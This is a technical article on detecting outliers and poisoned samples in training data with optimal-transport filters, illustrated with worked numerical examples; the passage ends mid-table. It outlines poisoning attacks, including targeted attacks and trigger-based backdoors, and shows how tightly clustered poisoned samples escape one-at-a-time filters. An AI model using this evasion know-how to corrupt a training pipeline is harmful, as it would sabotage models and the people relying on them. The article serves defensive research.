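# Filtering outliers and poisoned samples out of training data with optimal transport and sliced-Wasserstein distances

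## Corrupted training data and the cost of moving one dataset onto another

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from a training set, a collection of examples that an algorithm uses to adjust the model's parameters. Few training sets are entirely clean. Some samples are false, and some may come from a person who wants the model to fail. Data sanitization removes suspicious samples before training begins. One family of filters uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that measures the distance between two datasets as the least work needed to move one onto the other. These filters rely on the intuition that samples that don't belong with the rest tend to take more work to move.

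The contamination rate, written α, is the share of training samples that are corrupted, or the share that a user tells a filter to remove. An outlier is any sample that does not fit the bulk of the data, whether it is an error or a real but rare case.

### Faults, rare cases and poison

Measurement faults are the simplest kind of corruption. Pallage and Lesage-Landry (2025), in *Sliced-Wasserstein Distance-based Data Selection*, describe how they arise in virtual power plants, which are networks of batteries, solar panels and thermostats run as if they were one power station. A sensor may lose its calibration or break, the network may drop packets, and the software that collects the readings may store one twice or give it the wrong time. Cleaning the data can also add errors, such as a wrong conversion. The dataset they released with the paper covers the hourly electricity use of 197 customers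 in Montréal, grouped by three neighbouring substations, and contains a reading of 32.2 MWh. That is more than fifty times the top of the normal range at the busiest substation, which recorded roughly 100 to 600 kWh in the test months.

The same dataset also contains hours that look odd but are real. Its customers belong to a scheme that pays them to cut their consumption during announced hours, when the local grid needs relief. These hours are rare and depart from the usual pattern, but they are also the ones a grid operator has most reason to predict. A filter that removes them along with the impossible reading leaves the model without examples of them. Which hours to remove depends partly on the model's purpose. Pallage and Lesage-Landry themselves list unusual extreme events, along with sensor noise and meter outages, among the things that can disrupt predictions.

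Poisoned samples are those that an attacker has planted or altered to change the trained model, and attackers differ in the changes they want. Many systems train on data from the outside world. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) point out in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that an attacker may be able to plant a sample in such a system just by opening a user account.

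Some attackers try to raise the model's average error on ordinary inputs by placing samples that shift the boundary it learns between two classes. Koh and colleagues mainly study this case, which they call an indiscriminate attack.

Other attackers care about only one or a few targets. Koh and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a fake-news classifier to label every website from a certain domain as real news. The attacker benefits if the classifier still works on everything else, because the defender then won't notice the attack from the test score.

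A backdoor ties the bad behaviour to a trigger the attacker chooses, such as a small patch in the corner of an image or an odd phrase in a text. The poisoned samples pair the trigger with the label the attacker wants, and the trained model behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger.

Researchers count contamination in slightly different ways. In *Wasserstein Filtering*, Xu, Chen and Huang (2026) let an adversary inspect the whole dataset and rewrite up to a fraction α of its samples. Koh and colleagues let the attacker add points to a clean set, so adding 3% means that about 2.9% of the final set is poisoned. The difference is negligible at these rates but grows with the size of the attack.

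### What a filter does, and how to grade it

Koh and colleagues describe filtering in a form general enough to cover almost any method. The filter takes the combined training set, in which clean and corrupted samples are mixed and unmarked, and uses it to compute a score for how anomalous each sample is. It removes samples that score above a threshold, and the model trains on the rest. In the simplest of their examples, the score is a sample's distance from the centre of its class, and the defender might set the threshold to remove the most distant 5% of each class.

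The defender has to compute the centre from the contaminated data, so the errors shift the centre used to detect them. If the measurements are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the 10 is an error, the four correct values have a mean of 1.5, but the mean of all five is 3.2, which is larger than every correct value. The 10 is still farthest from the centre, but it might not be if there were more errors on the same side. The filter also has to discard good samples if the user sets α above the true share of corrupted samples, even if its ranking is perfect.

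Because the threshold is a choice, researchers often grade the ranking by itself, commonly with AUC-ROC or AUC-PR. AUC-ROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly picked bad sample ranks above a randomly picked good one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The curve plots the share of bad samples caught against the share of good samples wrongly removed. AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of removed samples that are bad and recall is the share of bad samples removed. Researchers usually estimate this area by going down the ranking and averaging the precision at each bad sample. Random guessing gives an AUC-PR of about the contamination rate.

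Suppose a detector ranks ten samples, two of them bad, and puts the bad ones in first and fourth place. The two bad and eight good samples form sixteen bad-good pairs. The first-place sample ranks above all eight good ones and the fourth-place sample ranks above six, so AUC-ROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Precision is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth, so AUC-PR is their average, 0.75, against a chance level of 0.2.

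AUC-ROC and AUC-PR can differ widely when corruption is rare. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 samples, ten of them bad, and a detector ranks forty good samples as the most suspicious, followed by all ten bad ones. Each bad sample still ranks above 950 of the 990 good ones, so AUC-ROC is 0.96, but AUC-PR is only about 0.12. A user who trusted the AUC-ROC and removed the top 1% would discard ten good samples and keep every bad one.

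### Transport plans and the Wasserstein distance

*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) describes optimal transport as a way of comparing distributions by working out how to move mass from one to the other. Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781, when he looked for the way to move piles of sand into holes of the same total volume with the least effort. For datasets, the mass is probability. Each sample in a set of n carries a mass of 1/n, and the cost of moving mass is the amount moved times the distance. Monge required every point to send all its mass to a single destination, which may be impossible when the two sets differ in size. Leonid Kantorovich removed this obstacle in 1942 by allowing a point to split its mass among several destinations.

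The result is a transport plan, a table π whose entry π<sub>ij</sub> is the mass that travels from sample x<sub>i</sub> of the first dataset to sample y<sub>j</sub> of the second. No entry is negative, each row adds up to the weight of its x<sub>i</sub>, and each column adds up to the weight of its y<sub>j</sub>. The Wasserstein distance, as Nguyen (2025), in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, defines it, is the cost of the cheapest plan. For two weighted datasets μ and ν,

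$$W_p(\mu,\nu)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,\lVert x_i-y_j\rVert^{p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With p = 1, the cost is the distance moved, and the minimum total cost is W1. With p = 2, the cost is the squared distance, and W2 is the square root of the minimum total cost. Both are metrics, meaning that they are zero only for identical distributions, they are the same in both directions, and the distance between two datasets is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

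In one dimension there is no need to search for the plan. Sort both datasets, then send the smallest value to the smallest, the second to the second, and so on. For two sets of n equally weighted samples, *Differentiable Generalized Sliced Wasserstein Plans* (2025) gives the formula

$$W_p^p(\mu,\nu)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert x_{(i)}-y_{(i)}\rvert^{p},$$

where x<sub>(i)</sub> is the i-th smallest value. Take 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 as the first set and 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 as the second. Four pairs coincide and cost nothing. The 10 moves six units to the 4 and carries a fifth of the mass, so W1 = 6/5 = 1.2, while W2 = √(36/5), or about 2.68.

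Nguyen proves that sorting is optimal by a swap argument. Suppose a plan crosses two routes, sending the 10 to the 3 and the 3 to the 4. The distances are 7 and 1, for a total of 8, compared with 6 for the sorted plan. With squared distances, the totals are 50 and 36. Uncrossing a pair of routes never increases either total, and repeating the step leads to the sorted plan.

Sorting also works for sets of different sizes if points can be split. For example, each of the five numbers has a weight of 0.2, and each of the four that remain after removing the 10 has a weight of 0.25. The procedure goes up both sorted lists and moves as much weight as possible at each step. The 0 in the second set gets 0.2 from the 0 in the first and the remaining 0.05 from the 1. The 1 in the second set then gets 0.10 from the 2, the 2 gets 0.15 from the 3, and the 3 gets all 0.2 from the 10. These moves cost 0.05,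 0.10, 0.15 and 0.2 × 7 = 1.4, so W1 = 1.7. Moving the weight at 10 directly, 0.05 to each of the other four numbers, also costs 1.7. When the cost is plain distance, several plans can tie for the lowest total.

### Slices, smoothing and prices

Real samples have many coordinates, and then no single ordering exists to sort them by. The sliced-Wasserstein distance gets around this with projections. Pick a direction θ, a vector of length one, and replace each sample by a single number, its inner product with θ. The sample becomes its shadow on a line, and sorting applies again. The distance averages the one-dimensional costs over all directions:

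$$SW_p^p(\mu,\nu)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[W_p^p(\theta\sharp\mu,\theta\sharp\nu)\big],$$

where θ♯μ is the projected dataset. In practice a program draws a finite number of random directions and takes the mean. Sorting is far cheaper than solving the full transport problem, but a shadow can hide a displacement. The point (6, 8) lies 10 units from the origin. Its shadow along (0.6, 0.8) also lies at 10, its shadow on the horizontal axis at 6, and along (0.8, −0.6) the shadow falls exactly on the origin.

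Entropic transport keeps all the coordinates and makes the problem itself easier. It adds a penalty to the cost, so that the task is to minimise

$$\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}C_{ij}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\log\pi_{ij},$$

where C<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between the two samples and λ > 0 sets the amount of smoothing. The penalty favours plans that spread mass over many routes. Sinkhorn's algorithm solves the smoothed problem by starting from a matrix with entries exp(−C<sub>ij</sub>/λ) and rescaling its rows and columns in turn until both add up to the right weights. A small λ gives nearly the exact plan but slows the algorithm down, and a large one blurs the plan. One side effect is that a dataset no longer has a cost of zero when the comparison is with itself.

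The dual potential can be understood as a price. If a haulier charges f<sub>i</sub> to collect a unit of mass at x<sub>i</sub> and g<sub>j</sub> to deliver a unit at y<sub>j</sub>, customers will accept only if f<sub>i</sub> + g<sub>j</sub> never exceeds the cost C<sub>ij</sub> of making the trip themselves. The highest income the haulier can earn under this limit equals the cost of the cheapest transport plan, and the prices that achieve it are the dual potentials. Income is the sum of price times weight, so a sample's potential is the rate at which the transport cost changes with that sample's weight. Only differences between potentials matter, since weight taken from one sample has to go to another. In the comparison of five numbers with four, each sample's potential is its own value, so shifting 0.01 of the weight from the 10 to the 3 lowers W1 by 0.01 × 7, from 1.70 to 1.63. In the entropic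 version, Sinkhorn's algorithm yields the potentials as a by-product, and Xu and colleagues use them to obtain a gradient over all sample weights at once.

### Mass times distance

The value 10 has a fifth of the mass in the five-number set and is on average 8.5 units from the other four values. Multiplying these gives 0.2 × 8.5 = 1.7, which is the cost of the sorted plan. This equality holds in any number of dimensions, as a short derivation shows.

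Let μ be the clean data, and let the corrupted version keep a share 1 − α of μ and place the remaining α at a single point x<sub>0</sub>. W1 has a dual form, which Ma, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Inference via robust optimal transportation*, state as follows: consider every function ψ whose value changes by at most one per unit of distance, take the difference between its averages over the two datasets, and find the largest such difference. For these two datasets most of the difference cancels, and what remains is α times the gap between ψ(x<sub>0</sub>) and the average of ψ over the clean data. The gap is widest when ψ falls off from x<sub>0</sub> as steeply as the rule allows, and then it equals D, the mean distance from the clean samples to x<sub>0</sub>. Hence

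$$W_1\big(\mu,\,(1-\alpha)\mu+\alpha\delta_{x_0}\big)=\alpha D,$$

where δ<sub>x₀</sub> denotes a unit of mass at x<sub>0</sub>. If the corrupted samples are spread out, D becomes the W1 distance between them and the clean ones. When the comparison is with some third dataset, αD is only the most by which the corruption can change the result.

A simulation by Ma and colleagues comes close to that maximum. They compare a cloud of points around (1, 1) with a contaminated cloud that has 80% of its points around (−1, −1) and 20% around (−9, −9). Both W1 and W2 are much larger than for clean data. The centres give a theoretical W1 of about 2.8 without the outliers and about 5.1 with them. The outliers are 11.3 units from (−1, −1), where they should be, and 0.2 × 11.3 accounts for the whole increase.

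D has no upper limit, so the distance can still be large when α is tiny. Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2021), in *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport*, note that the Wasserstein distance grows without bound as the stray mass moves away, however little of it there is. *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports poor transport plans and a large change in the distance with as few as 5% outliers. This sensitivity is a defect when estimating the distance between two clean populations, and both papers aim to correct it. It is useful for filtering, because the samples that inflate the distance are the ones a filter is meant to find.

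The rule also holds for single samples. Pallage and Lesage-Landry take two copies of a dataset of N samples, remove a different sample from each, and prove that the W1 distance between the copies is exactly the distance between the two removed samples divided by N − 1. W2 gives distance more influence relative to mass. If all the clean data sit at one point and a share α moves a distance D away, W1 is αD but W2 is √α·D, so moving 1% of the data a distance of 10 gives a W1 of 0.1 and a W2 of 1.

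Very different kinds of corruption can therefore shift a dataset by the same amount. In a set of 1,000 samples, one stray at a distance of 500 adds 0.5 to W1, and so do fifty strays at a distance of 10. The lone stray counts fifty times as much as each of the others. This weighting works very well for catching the impossible 32.2 MWh reading, but it doesn't protect rare but genuine samples, since neither mass nor distance depends on whether a sample is genuine. An attacker can also keep poisoned samples close to the clean data, where each one changes the transport distance only a little but may still change the trained model a good deal.

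## Scoring each sample by how much its removal shifts the data

To find the samples that inflate a transport distance, three filters remove samples one at a time and measure how far the rest of the data shifts. SWAD and FEAD come from Pallage and Lesage-Landry, and SinkMarg is the simplest of the three algorithms that Xu and colleagues propose for Wasserstein Filtering. When transport is measured by plain distance without smoothing, all three reduce to distances between pairs of samples, which explains most of what they catch and miss.

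### SWAD: a vote between reduced datasets

SWAD, short for sliced-Wasserstein anomaly detection, first appeared in a workshop paper by Pallage, Bélanger and colleagues (2024), *Sliced-Wasserstein-based Anomaly Detection and Open Dataset for Localized Critical Peak Rebates*. To test a sample z<sub>i</sub> in a dataset of N samples, the filter removes it and keeps the other N − 1. It then goes back to the full dataset, removes a different sample z<sub>j</sub> picked at random, and measures the sliced-Wasserstein distance between the two reduced datasets. If the distance is at least ε, that counts as a vote against z<sub>i</sub>. The filter repeats this with m random choices of z<sub>j</sub> and flags z<sub>i</sub> if the share of votes reaches a threshold p:

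$$\frac1m\sum_{j}\mathbf 1\big[SW_t(\hat P^{-i},\hat P^{-j})\ge\varepsilon\big]\ \ge\ p.$$

Here P̂<sup>−i</sup> is the dataset without z<sub>i</sub>, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The order of the distance is now t, because p is the voting threshold. Each sample in the dataset is the candidate once.

The second removal keeps the two datasets the same size, so all samples carry equal weight and sorting each projection pairs them one to one.

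In the earlier example of 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, with t = 1, removing the 10 leaves 0, 1, 2, 3, and removing the 3 leaves 0, 1, 2, 10. These sorted lists differ only in their last entry, so the distance between them is 7/4 = 1.75. The distances between removing the 10 and removing the 2, 1 or 0 are 2, 2.25 and 2.5, respectively. All four distances exceed ε = 1, so the 10 gets all four possible votes. Each of the other numbers gets one vote out of four, from its comparison with the 10, so any p between 0.25 and 1 separates the 10 from the rest.

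With ε = 0.5 and p = 0.7, the filter removes more samples. The 0 and the 3 now get three votes out of four and are removed along with the 10, leaving only 1 and 2. Pallage and Lesage-Landry consider it an advantage that users can make the filter more or less conservative by changing ε, and their three-group experiment shows the same effect. The user never specifies a contamination rate. In their tests of a version that splits the data, they tried p values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with 150 or 300 comparisons per sample and 40 random directions, and chose the settings that gave the trained model the lowest validation error.

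### Direct moves and relays

The two reduced datasets are identical except that one still contains z<sub>j</sub> and the other still contains z<sub>i</sub>. A transport plan between them has to close that difference. It can move z<sub>j</sub> straight to z<sub>i</sub>, or it can use a relay, in which z<sub>j</sub> moves to the position of a third sample, the third sample moves to the position of a fourth, and so on until one of them reaches z<sub>i</sub>. All other samples stay where they are, since moving them around in a loop would only add cost. The distance is therefore the cost of the cheapest relay:

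$$W_t^t(\hat P^{-i},\hat P^{-j})=\frac{1}{N-1}\ \min_{\text{relays}}\ \sum_{\text{hops}}(\text{length of hop})^t.$$

Pallage and Lesage-Landry do not give this general formula, but it explains their W1 result from the previous section (Lemma 1 in their paper). By the triangle inequality, a detour through other samples is never shorter than the direct route, so for t = 1 the optimal relay is a single hop and the distance is ‖z<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>j</sub>‖/(N − 1). For a given N, W1 therefore depends only on the distance between the two removed samples, however many others lie between them.

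Squared costs change this, because several short hops can be cheaper than a long one. If the removed samples lie at 0 and 2 and another sample lies at 1, the direct move costs 4 and the relay costs 1 + 1 = 2. Pallage and Lesage-Landry note that a cheaper plan may move more than one sample, and instead of computing it they put bounds on the distance. Their Proposition 1 states that

$$\frac{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert}{N-1}\ \le\ W_t(\hat P^{-i},\hat P^{-j})\ \le\ \frac{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert}{(N-1)^{1/t}}.$$

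The upper bound is the transport cost of the direct move. The lower bound holds because W<sub>t</sub> is never smaller than W<sub>1</sub>. The bounds coincide for t = 1 but differ by a factor of √(N − 1) for t = 2. This factor is 10 for 101 samples and 100 for 10,001.

### FEAD: a vote on pairwise distances

FEAD, the fast Euclidean approximation, replaces the sliced distance in each vote with the upper bound from Proposition 1. A sample gets a vote when

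$$\frac{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert}{(N-1)^{1/t}}\ \ge\ \eta,$$

where η takes the place of ε. Each comparison now takes one subtraction and one norm, with no projecting or sorting. The workshop version was simpler still and compared the plain distance ‖z<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>j</sub>‖ with η.

The two versions are the same filter. N doesn't change while the filter runs, so the divisor (N − 1)<sup>1/t</sup> only rescales the threshold. For any t, some value of η gives the same votes as t = 1. FEAD can approximate the size of an order-2 distance, but it can't reproduce how the samples in between affect that distance.

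Pallage and colleagues described FEAD in the workshop paper as less accurate than SWAD. The later paper limits this to orders other than 1, and a short calculation, which is not in either paper, supports the change. Along a direction θ, Lemma 1 applies to the projected data, and the distance between the two reduced datasets is |θ·(z<sub>i</sub> − z<sub>j</sub>)|/(N − 1). Averaging over all directions gives

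$$SW_1(\hat P^{-i},\hat P^{-j})=c_d\,\frac{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert}{N-1},$$

where c<sub>d</sub> depends only on the number of coordinates d. It is 2/π, or about 0.64, in two dimensions and 0.5 in three. Order-1 SWAD with enough directions therefore casts the same votes as FEAD with a rescaled threshold. With only 40 directions the factor varies a little from pair to pair, so in that case it is SWAD that approximates FEAD.

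### A definition from 1998

The rule of flagging a sample when most of the others are far from it is much older than SWAD. *Algorithms for Mining Distance-Based Outliers in Large Datasets* (Knorr and Ng, 1998) defines a DB(p, D)-outlier as an object for which at least a fraction p of the objects in the dataset lie more than a distance D away. With D = η(N − 1), the order-1 version of FEAD uses the same rule, except that it counts distances equal to D as far and leaves the candidate out of the count. FEAD also estimates the fraction from a random sample of comparisons, whereas Knorr and Ng compute it exactly.

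Pallage and Lesage-Landry don't cite this definition. They write that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet proposed an unsupervised anomaly detector based on optimal transport. That may well be true of SWAD at order 2, but at order 1 the transport argument gives a rule that database researchers already used. The argument adds a justification for that rule by showing that the distance in it is also the cost of a transport plan.

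The connection is useful because Knorr and Ng had already worked out what the rule does for familiar distributions. A standard test for normally distributed data flags values at least three standard deviations σ from the mean, and they report that DB(p, D) reproduces it with p = 0.9988 and D = 0.13σ. With such a small D and high p, the rule tests local density, flagging a sample only if its immediate surroundings are almost empty. SWAD uses a much lower p of 0.9, so a sample can have nearly a tenth of the data close by and still be flagged. This means ε has to be large enough that ordinary samples are not flagged.

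The same comparison can be put in terms of nearest neighbours. If at least 90% of the other samples lie at distance D or more, then at most 10% are closer than D. In a set of 1,001 samples, the FEAD vote with p = 0.9 therefore tests whether the 101st nearest neighbour is at least D away. *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* (2000) scores each sample by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour and declares the samples with the highest scores outliers. FEAD with p between 0.7 and 0.9 is close to that method with k set to between 10% and 30% of the data.

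Such a large k helps to explain why both filters miss local outliers, meaning samples that look odd only beside their near neighbours. Pallage and Lesage-Landry acknowledge this limitation, though they find that the filters work well when there is a clear majority group. They list nearest-neighbour detection among the classical methods, but their benchmarks compare the filters with local outlier factor and isolation forest instead. A comparison with nearest-neighbour detection at the same large k would show whether the transport distance adds anything.

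Knorr and Ng also used the rule to search National Hockey League player statistics for exceptional cases. With p = 0.997 and three attributes from the 1996 data (games played, goals and shooting percentage), the search flagged Chris Osgood, a goalkeeper who had played 50 games, taken one shot and scored. His record was unusual but correct. Knorr and Ng relied on a human expert to choose p and D and to decide whether each flagged case meant anything, but an automatic filter before training skips that review of flagged cases.

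### What squared costs add

Order 2 does use information that pairwise distances leave out. Take N samples on a line, sorted as z<sub>(1)</sub>, z<sub>(2)</sub> and so on, and remove the a-th from one copy and the b-th from the other, with a < b. The two reduced lists agree below position a and above position b. Between those positions one list is shifted by a single place, so sorting pairs each sample with its immediate neighbour. The cost is then

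$$W_2^2(\hat P^{-a},\hat P^{-b})=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=a}^{b-1}\big(z_{(i+1)}-z_{(i)}\big)^2.$$

The squared distance is the sum of the squared gaps between the removed samples, divided by N − 1. This is the relay formula with a stop at every sample along the way. The SWAD papers don't include a derivation, but the formula follows directly from the sorting rule.

The gaps between consecutive values in 0, 1, 2, 3, 10 are 1, 1, 1 and 7. Between the dataset without 0 and the dataset without 3, the squared gaps add up to 3, so W2 is √(3/4), or about 0.87. Between the dataset without 3 and the dataset without 10, they add up to 49, so W2 is 3.5. The table gives the distances for 10 and for 0, the correct value most likely to be mistaken for an outlier.

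| Removed pair | Order 1 | Order 2 | Upper bound for order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 3 | 1.75 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 10 and 2 | 2.00 | 3.54 | 4.00 |
| 10 and 1 | 2.25 | 3.57 | 4.50 |
| 10 and 0 | 2.50 | 3.61 | 5.00 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.50 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At order 2, the 10 is almost equally far from every other number because the single large gap dominates the sum. This makes ε a little easier to set. With p = 0.7, a sample needs three votes out of four. At order 1, the filter removes only the 10 if ε is above 0.5 and no greater than 2, a factor of four. At order 2, the range is from 0.71 to 3.54, a factor of five.

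The difference is larger when other samples fill the space between two samples. Suppose the dataset also contains 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, so the values run evenly from 0 to 10. The distance between 0 and 10 is still 10, but the squared gaps between neighbouring values now add up to 10 instead of 52. Order 2 therefore gives the end of a long, continuous tail a lower score than a lone value at the same distance. This makes real extremes less likely to be removed than isolated faults, provided intermediate cases lead up to them.

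When the data has more than one dimension, SWAD measures gaps in its one-dimensional projections rather than in the data itself. A sample far from two others can still project between them and make the gap look occupied.

The formula also suggests a faster way to run the filter. Pallage and Lesage-Landry introduced FEAD because SWAD is slow on large datasets, where each vote requires computing a new sliced distance. If all votes use the same set of directions, the program can sort each projection just once and store a running total of the squared gaps. Each comparison then takes one subtraction per direction. This would keep the gap information that FEAD discards.

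### SinkMarg and the mean distance

SinkMarg scores each sample by comparing the dataset without it to the full dataset, without a second removal or a vote. It first normalises the data. For each sample x<sub>i</sub>, it then sets that sample's weight to zero, gives each of the others a weight of 1/(N − 1), and uses Sinkhorn's algorithm to compute the entropic transport cost between the reweighted dataset and the original. This cost is the sample's leave-one-out score. SinkMarg removes the fraction α of samples with the highest scores, and the user must supply α. Xu and colleagues tried smoothing values λ of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

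They use entropic transport because the exact distance is expensive to compute in general. For a leave-one-out score, however, the exact distance has a simple form. The full dataset consists of the reduced dataset, with a share (N − 1)/N of the weight, plus a share 1/N at x<sub>i</sub>. This is the mass-times-distance rule with α = 1/N, and it gives

$$W_1(\hat P,\hat P^{-i})=\frac1N\cdot\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert.$$

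The score is the sample's mean distance to all the others, divided by N. Xu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

For the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the mean distances to the other four are 4, 3.25, 3, 3.25 and 8.5. Dividing by five gives scores of 0.8, 0.65, 0.6, 0.65 and 1.7.

The exact score also takes less computation than the approximation. On a dataset with 95,156 samples and three features, Xu and colleagues stopped SinkMarg after 24 hours, before it finished. Computing every mean distance in that dataset requires about 4.5 billion pairwise distances, which an ordinary computer can calculate in minutes.

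Mean distance does not measure local density. It is lowest near the middle of the data and never decreases further out. At a point between two others, it cannot exceed the larger of their two values. A sample surrounded by other samples can therefore never have the highest score, even if it sits in the middle of a large hole.

### What smoothing adds

One of Xu and colleagues' synthetic tests puts the corrupted samples in such a position. The clean data form two concentric circles, and the corrupted samples form a small cluster around (−0.5, −0.5), inside the outer circle. With 500 samples, 15% of them corrupted, SinkMarg reaches an AUC-ROC of 0.92 and an AUC-PR of 0.74. Xu and colleagues say all three of their algorithms can find hidden outliers because of the global geometry of the Wasserstein distance.

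SinkMarg's signal has to come from the entropic version of the distance, because ranking by the exact score would give an AUC-ROC of about 0.5 at best. About half of the clean samples belong to the outer circle, and nearly all of these have a larger mean distance to the rest of the data than the cluster does. The formula for the smoothed cost suggests how the entropic version produces the signal.

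When λ is very large, the penalty makes every sample spread its mass evenly over all destinations. The transport cost is then the average distance between a sample of the full dataset and a sample of the reduced one. Removing an outlier lowers that average. In the five-number example, the smoothed cost is 2.7 without the 10 and 3.8 without the 2, while the entropy term is the same in both cases. Heavy smoothing therefore reverses the ranking and puts the worst outlier last.

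Moderate smoothing brings in density. Let v<sub>i</sub> be the dual potential of x<sub>i</sub> when the dataset is compared with itself. Sinkhorn's algorithm stops when the rows and columns have the right sums, which means that

$$e^{v_i/\lambda}\sum_j e^{(v_j-C_{ij})/\lambda}$$

has the same value for every i. Only samples within a few λ of x<sub>i</sub> contribute much to the sum. If there are many of them and the density ρ<sub>i</sub> changes slowly over that range, the sum is roughly proportional to ρ<sub>i</sub>e<sup>v<sub>i</sub>/λ</sup>, and so v<sub>i</sub> equals a constant minus (λ/2) log ρ<sub>i</sub>. Taking away a weight of 1/N at x<sub>i</sub> changes the cost by about −v<sub>i</sub>/N, which gives

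$$\text{score}_i\approx\text{constant}+\frac{\lambda}{2N}\log\rho_i.$$

Samples in dense regions score higher, whereas most density-based detectors look for samples in sparse ones. An isolated sample can still score high, because the approximation fails when the sample has no close neighbours and its mass must move a long way.

This would explain the result on the circles, where 75 corrupted samples are packed into a patch several times as dense as the circles around it. It also fits the weaker result at 5% contamination, where the patch holds only 25 samples and the AUC-ROC falls to 0.72. The explanation is inferred from the printed formula, and nobody appears to have tested it by varying the cluster's density. If it is right, SinkMarg would also give high scores to a dense group of good samples.

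### Why clusters escape

Bad samples that lie close together are hard to detect with any test that removes one sample at a time. Removing one leaves the others in place, so the dataset changes little.

SWAD and FEAD can miss every bad sample in a tight cluster. A member of the cluster gets no votes from comparisons with other members, because the distance between them is close to zero. If 120 of 1,000 samples are bad and lie at nearly the same point, each bad sample can get votes from at most 880 of the other 999, or 88%. With p = 0.9 and a comparison with every other sample, none of them is flagged, however far the cluster is from the rest of the data. With 150 random comparisons, about a quarter of the bad samples would cross the threshold by chance.

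A tight cluster usually escapes detection once its share of the data exceeds 1 − p. Lowering p to 0.7 raises that limit to about 30%, but it also exposes more clean samples at the edge of the data to removal. Using order 2 doesn't help, because the cluster's members are close together under any order.

The exact leave-one-out score degrades more gradually. Suppose a cluster of bad samples makes up a share c of the data and lies at a distance D from a compact clean group. A bad sample's mean distance to the rest of the data is about (1 − c)D, and a clean sample's is about cD. The bad samples still rank first if c is below one half, but their lead shrinks as c grows. When the clean data are spread out, the lead can disappear at a smaller c, because the cluster raises the scores of the clean samples farthest from it.

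If the running example has three 10s instead of one, the data are 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 10, 10. The distances from one 10 to the other six numbers add up to 34. The distances from the 0 add up to 36, of which the three 10s contribute 30, so the correct value 0 now has the highest score. SWAD with ε = 1 and p = 0.7 flags no samples, since each 10 gets only four votes out of six, which is less than 0.7.

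Xu and colleagues also blame one-at-a-time scoring for SinkMarg's poor results on clustered outliers, but their measurements don't fit this explanation very well. In another synthetic test, the clean data form two interlocking half-circles and the corrupted samples form a tight cluster around (−2.5, −2.5). At 5% contamination, SinkMarg has an AUC-PR of only 0.30, while the exact score would have an AUC-PR of 1. The cluster is about four units from the middle of the clean data, and no clean sample is much more than two units from that point, so all 25 corrupted samples would have the largest mean distances.

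The approximation must have scrambled the ranking. The smoothing could be responsible, or Sinkhorn's algorithm may have stopped before the costs were accurate enough. The scores differ only by amounts on the order of 1/N, so small errors can change their order. At 15% contamination the AUC-PR rises to 0.88, although a larger cluster should give its members more protection.

The paper's other evidence comes from two benchmark datasets, vertebral and yeast, on which SinkMarg ranks anomalies worse than chance (AUC-ROC of 0.34 and 0.35). Xu and colleagues again attribute this to clustering, but two detectors that don't use transport also score below 0.5 on both datasets. This suggests that many of the labelled anomalies lie nearer the middle of the data than the normal samples do.

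One-at-a-time scores are still weak when clusters are large, as the seven numbers show. Removing one of the 10s shifts the data by 34/42, or 0.81, which is less than the 0.86 shift from removing the 0. Removing all three 10s together shifts the data by 3/7 × 8.5, or 3.64. This is more than the shift from removing any other three numbers, and 1.5 times the sum of the three separate shifts.

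## Choosing the whole set of samples to remove at once

Wasserstein Filtering looks for the set of samples whose joint removal shifts the data most. Xu and colleagues fix a contamination rate α and keep the (1 − α)n of the n samples whose distribution lies farthest, in W1, from the full contaminated dataset:

$$\hat S=\arg\max_{|S|=(1-\alpha)n} W_1(\hat P,\hat P_S).$$

Here P̂ is the full dataset and P̂<sub>S</sub> is the kept set S, each with its samples weighted equally. SinkMarg approximates this search by testing samples one at a time. The paper's other two algorithms, SinkWF and SlicedWF, adjust the weights of all samples together.

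### Why the largest shift can single out bad samples

Maximising a distance seems an odd way to recover clean data, but the distance is measured from a dataset that contains the corruption. That dataset is a mixture of the kept samples, with a share 1 − α of the weight, and the removed samples R, with a share α. The mass-times-distance rule then gives

$$W_1(\hat P,\hat P_S)=\alpha\,W_1(\hat P_S,\hat P_R).$$

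The equality is exact, although Xu and colleagues write their objective differently. Since α is fixed, the filter searches for the set of αn samples with the highest transport cost to the remaining samples.

When a filter chooses the whole set at once, samples in a tight cluster are no longer protected by being close to each other. If the filter removes half of the cluster, the removed mass can travel almost no distance to the half left behind, but if it removes the whole cluster, all of that mass has to travel to the clean data.

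The distance between the two groups is symmetric, so it can't be used to tell which group is bad. The filter discards the smaller group, and at α = 1/2 it could discard either half.

In the example dataset 0, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10, 10, both 10s are errors. The exact leave-one-out score of each number is the sum of its distances to the other six, divided by 42. The sum is 38 for the 0 and 32 for each 10, so their scores are 0.90 and 0.76. No other number scores above 0.55. A leave-one-out filter set to remove two numbers therefore removes the correct 0 first, and then only one of the 10s.

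The joint search compares pairs instead. These are the three pairs that shift the data most, along with the pair that the leave-one-out score picks:

| Removed pair | W1 between removed and kept numbers | Shift of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 6.4 | 1.83 |
| 0 and 3 | 5.5 | 1.57 |
| 0 and 4 | 4.8 | 1.37 |
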